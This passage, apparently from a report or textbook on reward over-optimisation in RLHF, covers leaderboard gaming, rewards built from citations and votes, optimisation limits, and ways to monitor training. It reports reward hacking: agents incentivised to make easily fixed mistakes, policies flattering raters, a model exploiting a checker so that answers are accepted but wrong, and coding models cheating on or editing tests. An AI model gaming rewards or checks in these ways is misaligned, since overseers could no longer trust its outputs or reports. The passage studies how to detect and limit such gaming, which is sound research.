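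Singh and colleagues had claimed much larger gains, but their simulation cannot establish how large the gains are. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. As Arena pointed out, the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose.

Their tests on the real leaderboard are more useful. They entered two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where many of them work, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable, but four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is harder to explain by chance alone, which suggests that choosing between real variants can matter more than luck.

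Choosing one of 27 variants is mild selection, with a KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats. Training between tests can move a model much further. Under the policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, Arena gives companies testing unreleased models the conversations to help them improve.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every variant's score and limiting how many a company can test at once, for example to three. The 2026 policy does neither. It lets every company test several variants, as far as the site has capacity, and see the results privately. When a company releases a model it has already tested, the site marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Waiting for new votes corrects for lucky scores, but companies can still select variants for whatever voters happen to like.

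### Training on the leaderboard's data

Some companies also received far more data than others. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. Arena objected that a claim of 8.8% for open models left out models such as Llama, and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides largely agree when they count the same models. Arena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any company could test variants and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

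Having last month's leaderboard questions helps a developer with this month's because some are repeated. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of its training data that came from the leaderboard. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site's users, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For ArenaHard, GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

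| Share of leaderboard data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge stayed flat or fell slightly. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with no human judges, so the result is not evidence of gains on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose the benchmark because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with those of the live leaderboard. But a test that ranks very different models correctly may not accurately compare three versions of one model that differ only in their training data.

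The MMLU results show that the gain was specific, but not that the answers got worse. A model can become much better at writing explanations or following instructions without learning new facts. Someone would have to check the ArenaHard answers for accuracy to find out whether the extra wins reflected better answers.

### From votes to behaviour

Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar*, reports that Arena's revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026. Arena earns this by selling AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on its users' judgements. Developers can use these analyses to find real weaknesses in their models, but also to learn what voters like.

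The site has made some forms of cheating harder. In July 2025 it improved its detection of conversations in which users try to identify the model, and it discards those votes, which make up less than 4% of the total. Since September 2025 it has also removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. This should catch people who vote at random, but a coordinated group could avoid it by voting normally most of the time, just as attackers could evade the filter in the Community Notes simulations.

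Arena no longer relies only on votes. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The leaderboard measures what happens in real sessions, such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to try again. In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as taking unauthorised actions or falsely reporting that a task is complete. These measures can reveal problems that a voter comparing two answers would miss.

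Behavioural measures can also reward the wrong thing. One of Arena's original scores measured how quickly an agent recovered after a failed command. An agent that made no mistakes got no credit, and any successful command after a failure counted as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the failure. Another score measured whether agents fixed their mistakes after users corrected them, so agents that made more mistakes had more chances to score. Training an agent on these scores could have taught it to make mistakes that were easy to fix. Arena changed both scores in autumn 2026.

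### Citations as a reward for research ideas

A citation takes more effort than a vote and usually comes from someone with relevant expertise. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train models to judge and propose research ideas. They also call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback, but it uses neither ratings nor bridging.

The dataset contained 720,341 pairs of papers, 83% of them in physics, drawn from 2.1 million scientific papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and period. One had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. A language model read both papers' titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and predicted which had more citations. It received a reward of 1 when it was right and 0 when it was wrong.

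The researchers tested these judges on papers outside the training data. They showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the judge chose the right paper both times, so independent random guesses would score 25%. The table shows accuracy before and after training for judges with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters.

| What the judge had to predict | 4B before | 4B after | 30B before | 30B after |
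|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, same fields as training | 58.1% | 77.3% | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 64.7% | 80.9% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a conference | 65.3% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 70.5% | 82.6% | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology papers | 53.1% | 56.3% | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The larger judge slightly outperformed GPT-5.4 Thinking, which scored 81.6% on the first test. Judges trained only on computer science also improved in other fields. In physics, the larger judge rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% after training on all fields. Biology was harder, and the smaller judge got only five more of the 160 pairs right there.

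A famous author may attract citations regardless of a paper's quality. To reduce this effect, Tong and colleagues built a test from pairs of papers linked to the same academic. They built another from papers on closely matched topics. Training improved accuracy on these tests by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the judges had learned more than which authors and topics were popular.

The review scores are the best check on quality because they come from experts who were asked to assess the papers. But the test compared papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's scores, which typically differed by about six points on a ten-point scale. It shows that the judge can distinguish very good papers from very bad ones, which is easier than choosing between several promising ideas.

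### Who judged the ideas

Tong and colleagues then used the smaller judge as a reward model. The policy read a highly cited paper from 2025 and wrote eight titles and abstracts for possible follow-up studies. The judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the fraction of its comparisons that it won. The average reward in such a tournament is always one half, so to see whether the ideas are improving, developers have to compare them with something outside the group.

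A panel of GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro compared the trained model's ideas with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's idea for 81.5% of papers from the training period and 83.0% of later ones.

The panel is not very independent of the reward model, because both consisted of language models given the same prompt, to predict which of two papers would have more citations. The researchers also trained a policy using the small judge without its citation training, and that policy still won 73.0% of comparisons on papers from the training period. Most of the advantage over an even split therefore came without any citation training. The untrained judge may already have had some ability to recognise which ideas matter, or the policy may have learned to write abstracts that language models tend to choose.

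When the panel judged real papers, it correctly predicted which had more citations 84.4% of the time, but it may not be as accurate on proposed ideas. The abstract of a finished paper describes completed work, whereas the abstract of a proposed study can include any predicted result. A policy could therefore win by predicting more impressive results, and neither the reward model nor the panel could check whether the method would work.

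Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated the ideas mainly with language models and did not test them experimentally. They propose carrying out some of the ideas in future work. Researchers could also compare ideas from the trained and original models without knowing which model produced each one. This would take fewer resources and would show whether experts share the panel's preferences, though a promising abstract can mislead experts too.

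### Votes on programming answers

Programmers on Stack Overflow can often try an answer before voting on it, which should make their votes more informative than votes based on tone. In *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024) used these votes to train a model with 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to answer Python questions. They left out questions and answers containing code, links or images, so the model learned only from written explanations.

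Raw vote counts depend on a question's age and popularity, and a few answers have enormous totals. The researchers therefore tried two adjusted scores. The first divided an answer's votes by the number of answers to the question and limited extreme values. The second used a logarithmic scale, on which 7 votes count as 3 points and 63 votes as 6, and added a point if the asker had accepted the answer. They trained one reward model to predict the first score and another to predict which of two answers had the higher second score.

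Both reward models were accurate on held-out data (93% and 95%), although the researchers measured accuracy differently for each. Training with the first was stable and raised the average reward. The second was not a safe target for optimisation, despite its high accuracy on existing answers, because the policy trained with it began repeating words and writing incoherent sentences.

Even the successful run gives little evidence of better answers. The average reward rose from 0.126 to 0.187, while standard measures of similarity to human answers barely changed. The researchers also marked answers to 100 questions as useful or not. ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, ranked the useful answers better than either reward model did. The model's average score on the simplest version of ROUGE fell slightly during reinforcement learning, from 0.190 to 0.188.

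## Limits on how hard to optimise

The Stack Overflow policy began repeating words even though its reward model was 95% accurate on existing answers. Accuracy on existing data therefore does not make a score safe to optimise without limit, and developers need some way to restrain optimisation. The available methods differ in what they guarantee, and many address only errors in the reward model, not errors in the human ratings.

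### Caps on how common an output can become

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a limit called a quantilizer. It ranks outputs from a trusted source, such as a person or a starting model, by score. It then picks at random from the top fraction $q$ instead of always taking the highest. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the guarantee that the expected harm from picking from the top 10% is at most 10 times that of the source, and from the top 1% at most 100 times.

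The reason is simple. Picking from the top 10% discards nine-tenths of the outputs, so each remaining output becomes ten times as likely as before, and no output can gain more than that. If $P_0$ is the source's probability of some type of output and $P_q$ the quantilizer's, then

$$P_q\le\frac{P_0}{q}$$

A harmful output that the source produces once in 10,000 times can appear at most once in 1,000, even if it always gets the top score. The bound holds regardless of why the score is wrong, so it covers both rating error and reward-model error.

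Best-of-n sampling has a matching bound. It can return a type of output only if that type turns up among the $n$ samples. For a type with baseline probability $e$, the chance of this is

$$1-(1-e)^n\le n\,e$$

The earlier exploit makes up one response in a thousand, so best-of-16 returns it at most 1.6% of the time. The same limit applies to any rule, however bad, that picks one of 16 samples.

A quantilizer with $q=1/16$ has the same cap as best-of-16, but if scores are normally distributed, its outputs average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16. However, using it requires knowing the score that marks the top sixteenth for each prompt, and then drawing 16 samples on average to find one above that threshold. Best-of-n is easier to run and scores almost as high.

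These caps protect mainly against rare failures. If 20% of the starting model's responses agree with a mistaken user, a cap of 16 times that rate is above 100%, so it doesn't limit how common such responses can become.

Caps also weaken quickly when selection is repeated. If a chatbot picks the best of 16 replies at each of five turns, a particular five-turn exchange can become $16^5$ (about a million) times as common. Selection compounds in training too. Meta's chatbot learned from the best of four responses at each of roughly 10,000 steps, and each step started from the model that the previous one had produced, so a cap on each step puts almost no limit on how far the final model can move from the original.

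*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) adds the condition that the guarantee is useful when the score may overrate outputs but cannot underrate them by much. Otherwise, large overratings and underratings can cancel out, so the average error looks small even though selection keeps the overrated outputs. Anyone using the bound should therefore measure average overrating separately from underrating.

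Carey also tested quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximise the points leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. They did clearly better than a system that imitated all the demonstrations only on the hopping robot task, and only when they used the top 1%.

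On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. One of these was pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that a trained quantilizer only approximates the ideal one. It also has less data to learn from, since the top tenth of 380 pinball games is 38 games. The cap limited the damage from a flawed score but did not ensure improvement.

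### Two ways to measure distance

Reinforcement learning usually relies on KL divergence instead of a cap, and KL is much more permissive towards rare exploits. Suppose a policy produces an exploit with probability $x$ and otherwise keeps the starting model's proportions. Its KL divergence is

$$x\log\frac{x}{e}+(1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-e}$$

If the starting model produces an exploit with probability $e=0.001$, a policy that raises this to $x=0.36$ and changes nothing else has a KL divergence of 1.84 nats from the starting model. Best-of-16 sampling has the same divergence, yet it returns the exploit at most 1.6% of the time. A developer who saw only the KL divergence could not tell these two policies apart.

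The chi-squared divergence separates them. It averages the squared change in each response's relative probability:

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

Making a response 360 times as likely increases the chi-squared divergence far more than the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. For best-of-n, the chi-squared divergence is $n^2/(2n-1)-1$, or 7.26 when $n$ is 16. For the policy that produces the exploit 36% of the time, it is 129.

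The table shows how common an exploit could become under each kind of limit, with each limit set to the value for best-of-16.

| Limit | Exploit starts at 1 in 1,000 | Exploit starts at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at most 16 times the baseline | 1.6% | 0.0016% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 7.26 | 8.6% | 0.27% |
| KL divergence of 1.84 nats | 36% | 16.5% |

These are the worst policies each limit allows, and training may not find them. But the gap widens as the exploit becomes rarer, and testing is most likely to miss rare exploits.

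A limit on chi-squared divergence from the starting model also prevents the catastrophic Goodhart effect, provided the error has a finite variance. A policy can change the average of any quantity by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times that quantity's standard deviation under the starting model, so it cannot gain an arbitrarily high score while staying close to that model.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, added a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty used in training. If rewards span a range $R$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ alone can make a response up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference model. Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers this limit to roughly $1+R/\beta$. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the limit falls from about 485 million to about 21. The method needs only a one-line change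 to direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Huang and colleagues proved that their method does nearly as well as any policy whose typical responses are well represented in the training comparisons. DPO's guarantee is much weaker because it depends on how well the data cover every policy the model could learn, including bad ones.

In their proof, however, a good policy is one that the raters would prefer. The guarantee concerns errors in the reward model, so if the raters like flattery, more data will make the policy better at flattering them. The proof also assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues proved that no method can offer the same guarantee when preferences do not fit this model, as may happen in a divided community.

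### A limit based on correlation with quality

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a guarantee that can cover both the raters' errors and the reward model's. The guarantee is based on the correlation $\rho$ between score and true reward on the starting model's outputs. If true reward means the actual quality of an output, both kinds of error can lower this correlation.

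Measure score and quality in standard deviations. The score then equals $\rho$ times quality, plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with quality and has a variance of 1. Optimisation can raise the average remainder by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

$$\text{gain in quality}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{gain in score}-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right)$$

The penalty that matches this bound weakens as the correlation $\rho$ rises. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, the penalty's strength is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the standard deviation of the score, or 0.87 standard deviations when $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.44 when $\rho = 0.9$.

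For best-of-n sampling with normally distributed scores, the bound gives the correlation needed to be certain that selection improves quality:

| Samples ($n$) | Gain in score | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | 0.93 |

A score that correlates only weakly with quality is enough to choose safely between two drafts, but choosing safely among 100 requires a very strong correlation. As a rough guide, if quality and the score are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.76 between them means that a careful judge would prefer the higher-scoring response in about 77% of pairs.

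The bound is cautious because it allows for the worst error consistent with the correlation. In the earlier example with equal amounts of quality and independent noise, the correlation is 0.71, which is too low for a guarantee at $n=16$. But selection at that level still raises quality by 1.25 standard deviations. A developer who knew that the errors were independent and normal could safely select much harder than the bound allows.

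Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL penalties in RLHF and in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose regulation. Chi-squared penalties often led to a higher true reward, and their results depended less on setting the penalty to exactly the right strength, which is useful when that strength is uncertain.

### Stopping near the peak

Early stopping limits optimisation without a new penalty. The developer saves versions of the model during training, measures the quality of each, and releases the best. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Early stopping addresses only the errors that the quality measure can detect, so if the original raters judge the saved versions, it will catch the reward model's errors but not the raters' own.

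The equivalent for best-of-$n$ sampling is to choose the right $n$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called HedgeTune. It takes a set of responses that have both a score and a trusted measure of quality, and ranks them by score. Best-of-$n$ gives a response at percentile $u$ a weight of $nu^{n-1}$, so HedgeTune can reweight the same responses to estimate average quality for any $n$. It then looks for the $n$ at which this average stops rising.

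The estimate becomes less reliable as $n$ grows, because most of the weight falls on a few top responses. A set of 1,000 responses gives about as much precision as 121 equally weighted ones at $n=16$, but only 20 at $n=100$. A looser limit therefore needs more checking.

HedgeTune also assumes that quality has at most one turning point as $n$ increases. This holds when quality changes direction at most once along the score ranking, as it does if only the very top scores are misleading. Khalaf and colleagues present it as a theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles by score are good, the rest are bad, and the top 0.1% are good again. The chance of selecting a good response rises to 61% at $n=3$, falls to 5% at $n=40$ and rises again to 63% at $n=1{,}000$.

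The team also studied soft best-of-n, which draws $n$ responses and picks one at random, giving higher-scoring responses better odds. In one simulation, the score was reliable except among the top 5% of 60,000 responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. With well-chosen odds, soft best-of-n achieved about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n once $n$ reached about 50.

In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on labels from a gold model, adding 25% noise to the labels for some of them. When stronger selection made the gold score rise and then fall, the right setting kept the score at its peak. The best setting was not to select at all when the reward model was consistently wrong.

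### Several reward models at once

Coste and colleagues proposed scoring each response with an ensemble of reward models as a remedy for over-optimisation. The ensemble can use the average score, or subtract a penalty from it when the scores differ. This suits noisy labels, which led the separately trained reward models in their experiments to learn different mistakes.

Suppose five reward models all give response A 2 points, but give response B 5, 5, 4, 1 and 0. B has the higher average, 3 points, but its scores have a variance of 4.4. Subtracting half the variance lowers B to 0.8, so the ensemble ranks A higher. Suppose a third response, C, flatters the user and gets 3 points from every model. Its scores have no variance, so C keeps its 3 points and ranks first.

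Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) examined errors that the reward models in an ensemble share. Averaging the models doesn't remove these errors, just as pooling raters doesn't remove a bias they share. Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to learn the same rater mistakes, so an ensemble mainly reduces the errors that differ between models.

### Rewards that stop at a threshold

Another way to discourage extreme responses is to stop paying for extra score once a response is good enough. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) used constraints of this kind in RLHF. In the simplest version, training replaces the score $r$ with $\min(r,\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy becomes

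$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\min(r(x,y),\,\tau)/\beta}$$

Any two responses above the threshold now keep the relative odds they had in the starting model. Suppose 10% of the starting model's responses are ordinary ones that pass the threshold, and another 0.1% are exploits, which also pass. Exploits then make up at most $0.1/10.1$, or about 1%, of the optimal policy's responses, however weak the KL penalty is. Without the threshold, a weak enough penalty would make almost every response an exploit. As $\beta$ shrinks, the policy with the threshold approaches a quantilizer.

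A threshold has the same weakness as a quantilizer when the error is common. If 20% of responses agree with a mistaken user, and 30% of those pass the threshold but only 5% of the corrections do, agreement can rise to 60%. The threshold prevents any further increase, but 60% is still three times the original rate.

Thresholds are also useful when the reward combines several scores. Meta gave its heart score a fixed weight, so a reply that was already likely to earn a heart could still earn more reward by becoming more cheerful. A threshold would have removed that incentive once the reply was pleasant enough. The threshold has to apply to each response, because a policy can keep its average score within a limit while still producing a few extreme responses.

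### Planning for a wrong reward model

Robust optimisation treats the trained reward model as one of many that could be right. The standard version, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across all reward models within some distance $\delta$ of the trained one.

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue that this is too pessimistic. Their alternative, DRRO, minimises worst-case regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the same reward model. If an imagined change makes every policy worse, DRRO does not count this against the chosen policy.

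Suppose three responses score 1, 0.8 and 0, and the scores could be wrong by a total of 2 points. DRO gives each response a probability of one third, even though one looks much worse than the others. DRRO also spreads probability across all three but still uses their ranking, giving them 53%, 43% and 3%.

Wang and colleagues compared several methods using the same software, prompts and starting model, a version of Qwen with 0.5 billion parameters. One reward model provided the training score, and a larger one provided the evaluation score. The two models ranked 85.7% of pairs the same way. The table shows both scores for each method at the point where the evaluation score was highest. Scores are gains over the starting model, averaged over five runs.

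| Method | Evaluator's score | Training score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO, which compares responses within a group | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| BSPO, which avoids unfamiliar responses | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
| InfoRM, a different way to train the reward model | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
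| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| DRRO, simple version | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| DRRO, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

The full version of DRRO did best. It spreads its correction over several responses and allows for larger errors as the policy moves away from the starting model. The simple version did slightly worse than plain PPO. The ensembles, BSPO, InfoRM and DRO all peaked below PPO and GRPO, neither of which had a special safeguard.

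The comparison may undervalue these methods because it scores each one at its peak. PPO looks good if someone stops it at 27 nats, but without a trusted evaluator nobody knows when to stop. A safeguard that lowers the peak could still be worthwhile if it makes quality fall more slowly afterwards, which a table of peaks cannot show.

The test also favours DRRO in some ways. DRRO's inventors ran the comparison and used the evaluator's judgements to tune the method's settings, including its allowance for error. The test also used only one small policy, and its evaluator was a reward model rather than a person. The result is good evidence that DRRO can reduce reward-model error in this setting, but the test did not measure rating error. If both reward models had learned to give confident mistakes high scores, the test would have counted those mistakes in DRRO's favour.

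### What caution costs

Strict limits can also block real improvement. A cap of 16 times the baseline probability applies to excellent responses as well as exploits. If the starting model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-16 will return a solution at most 0.16% of the time, even with perfect scoring. Wang and colleagues' result for DRO shows that excessive caution can do more harm than good.

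How much gain a limit gives up depends on errors the developer may not know about. In the earlier best-of-n example, if the one-in-a-thousand exploit exists, stopping at 16 samples keeps 84% of the best possible gain, while going to 1,000 makes responses worse than no selection. If the exploit does not exist, stopping at 16 gives up 45% of the gain available at 1,000. Under Gao's formula for reinforcement learning, going to twice the optimal distance also loses more than stopping halfway to it.

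This favours limiting optimisation somewhat when nobody has looked for exploits, but the developer has good reason to relax the limit as checking makes a serious exploit less likely.

Better ratings can also raise quality without more optimisation. In the noise-only version of the same example, 16 samples judged by four independent raters improve quality as much as about 49 samples judged by one, while limiting exploits more tightly. The case for a strict limit on optimisation is far weaker where a program can reliably check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding.

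### Choosing the setting

Each of these methods has a setting that someone must choose, and the scores alone cannot determine which value gives the best quality. Suppose a developer has the scores of a million responses. They could all be exactly right, in which case it is best to set no limit, or the top 5% could be wrong, in which case selecting hard would be harmful. In their first simulation, Khalaf and colleagues kept the scores fixed and changed how many of the top ones were misleading, and the best setting changed too.

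KL divergence and ensemble disagreement do not solve the problem. They describe how far the policy has moved and how much the reward models differ, and both can be the same whether quality is rising or falling. The developer needs some information about quality from outside the score:

| Limit | Setting | Outside information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer or best-of-n | $q$ or $n$ | How often the starting model produces harmful or overrated responses |
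| KL or chi-squared penalty | Strength of the penalty | How well the score tracks quality |
| Early stopping | When to stop | Quality of successive versions |
| Ensemble | Number of models and penalty for disagreement | Size of the errors that all members share |
| Threshold | Highest score to reward | The score at which quality stops rising |
| Robust optimisation | Size of the errors to allow for | Typical gap between score and quality |

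Huang and colleagues offer a partial exception from theory, a default strength for their penalty that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons. This default carries a guarantee, though a weaker one than the best strength would give, and they say it is unclear how to find the best strength from data. The default protects only against mistakes in predicting the raters, so a developer cannot use it to decide how far to trust the raters themselves.

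Borrowing an optimisation limit from another project is risky. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, PPO peaked at 27 nats and GRPO at 39, although both used the same starting model, prompts and reward model. A limit tuned for one training algorithm could therefore be wrong for another, and different prompts or raters could also change the right limit.

The outside measure can also be over-optimised. Keeping the best of 50 settings is best-of-n selection, as it was with Meta's leaderboard variants. Checking the winner on new responses corrects for luck but not for mistakes the measure makes consistently, which is a reason to use it sparingly and to keep it different from the ratings that supplied the reward.

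## Monitoring for the point where ratings stop tracking quality

Reward keeps rising after quality peaks, so a developer needs other measurements to find the peak. Quick, cheap measurements mainly detect errors in the reward model. Finding errors in the ratings themselves usually takes a slower check by people who work differently from the raters.

### Training statistics

Every training run produces records of reward and KL divergence without extra work. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied training in which an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong and sometimes accepts a wrong one. They proved that no monitor can detect these mistakes from the training records alone, because the rewards depend only on the checker's verdicts. The same verdicts would have produced the same records if every accepted answer had been right.

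The same reasoning applies to ratings. If 70% of raters approve of an answer, training proceeds identically whether they are right or mistaken. The proof allows for any pattern of mistakes, but a developer who already knows from a source outside the training records that raters favour long answers can check whether answers are getting longer.

In one experiment, a small language model had to replace the digits in a sequence, and the checker looked only at the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

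In simpler simulations, the change in correctness during training depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, correctness rose along with reward. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Checking a sample of highly rated answers before training can therefore give an early warning that correctness may fall.

KL divergence is a weak warning sign of over-optimisation because, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out, a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with little increase in KL.

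Growing disagreement among reward models is a sign that the policy has moved beyond the text they were trained on. In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023), groups of 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less. But as reinforcement learning went on, their rankings of the policy's summaries increasingly diverged, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

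It is not a measure of how wrong their average is. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the error that all judges share, with variance $C$, from the error peculiar to each judge, with variance $U$. For $J$ judges,

$$\text{error variance of the average}=C+\frac{U}{J},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\,U$$

Suppose five judges share no error and $U=1$. Their disagreement is 0.8 and the error variance of their average is 0.2. Five other judges with $C=1$ and $U=0.25$ have a disagreement of only 0.2, a quarter as much, but the error variance of their average is 1.05, about five times as large. Afrin and Shihab also proved that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal the shared error, because the scores would be the same if quality were higher and every judge's error were lower by the same amount.

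### Changes in the text

A program can count words, lists and stock phrases in every output, so it can detect small changes early. In a sample of 10,000 replies from each version, even the smaller rise in "bye" messages at Meta, from 0.72% to 2.0%, would be almost eight standard errors.

Text counts also reveal some errors that reward models share. In *Helping or Herding?*, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the training comparisons contained lists. After reinforcement learning, the share was roughly 50%, even when the reward was an average of five reward models. Summaries doubled in length. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so measuring their disagreement gave no warning. Reward-model error probably caused the increase in lists, because people had shown no preference for them in the comparisons.

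When the team instead trained the model for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. A developer who tracked only the accuracy score would have missed the loss of detail, but counting the numbers in the summaries would have revealed it.

Loss of variety is another warning sign. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, observed that responses to the same prompt became more alike late in training, and that the reward model gave them nearly identical scores. A shrinking spread of scores within each prompt is easy to track, but it doesn't always indicate a problem, since correct answers to an arithmetic question should all be alike.

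Another method is to edit the outputs and score them again. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes "evaluator stress tests", which compare how much a score changes when someone alters the formatting with how much it changes when they damage the meaning. If removing bullet points lowers a response's score by 0.8 points and replacing a true date with a false one lowers it by only 0.1, recent gains in score are suspect. Developers can also use the edited versions to check human raters for errors, because they know which version contains the false date.

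All these measures miss false claims written in an unchanged style. They also depend on someone choosing what to count. Too much RLHF can make a model verbose, sycophantic or rigid without measurable reward hacking, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). People who read many outputs may notice such changes first, as OpenAI's expert testers did before the GPT-4o update.

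### Signals inside the models

Researchers have also looked for warnings in activations, the numbers that a network computes while it processes text. Huang, Xia and colleagues compared a policy's activations for pairs of responses. The activations were less alike when one response was preferred and the other rejected than when both had the same label, and the gap widened in deeper layers. Pairs with similar activations also received similar reward scores. The team used these signals to update the reward model during training, which raised win rates on a standard chatbot test by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. This is evidence that activations contain information about approval, but a signal that tracks people's preferences will also reflect their mistakes. The results don't establish an error rate for detecting over-optimisation.

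*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes a more direct alarm, based on a reward model trained to discard information irrelevant to people's preferences. The alarm flags responses whose representation inside the reward model lies unusually far from those of the starting model's responses. Across four language models, the share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and rose sharply when reward hacking appeared. The alarm works only with this type of reward model, since outliers in an ordinary one did not reliably correspond to hacking. GPT-4 labelled responses as hacks by looking for known patterns, such as excessive caution and repetition. The alarm would probably miss flattery that was already common in the starting model's responses.

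Other detectors have published error rates. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tested one on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on varying amounts of reward-hacking data. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. The lowest score was for a model trained with one of the smallest shares of hacking data. Such models most resemble the early stage of hacking, when a warning is most useful. The study used GPT-4o's judgements as the correct answers.

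*HACKTRACE* (2026) detects cheating while a model is writing code. On a ranking score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, its detector scored 0.996 on tasks where the model could read the tests but not change them, and 0.962 where it could edit them. Detectors trained only on whether cheating had succeeded scored 0.85 to 0.93 at separating successful shortcuts from honest passes, but only 0.47 and 0.16 at separating failed attempts to cheat from honest failures, so they could miss a model that is still learning to cheat.

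Reasoning effort is another clue, because a model that has found a shortcut can earn its reward with less reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) found that measuring this effort detected cheating in mathematics tests better than reading the model's written reasoning did. The method is less suited to ordinary advice, where an honest answer may need little reasoning.

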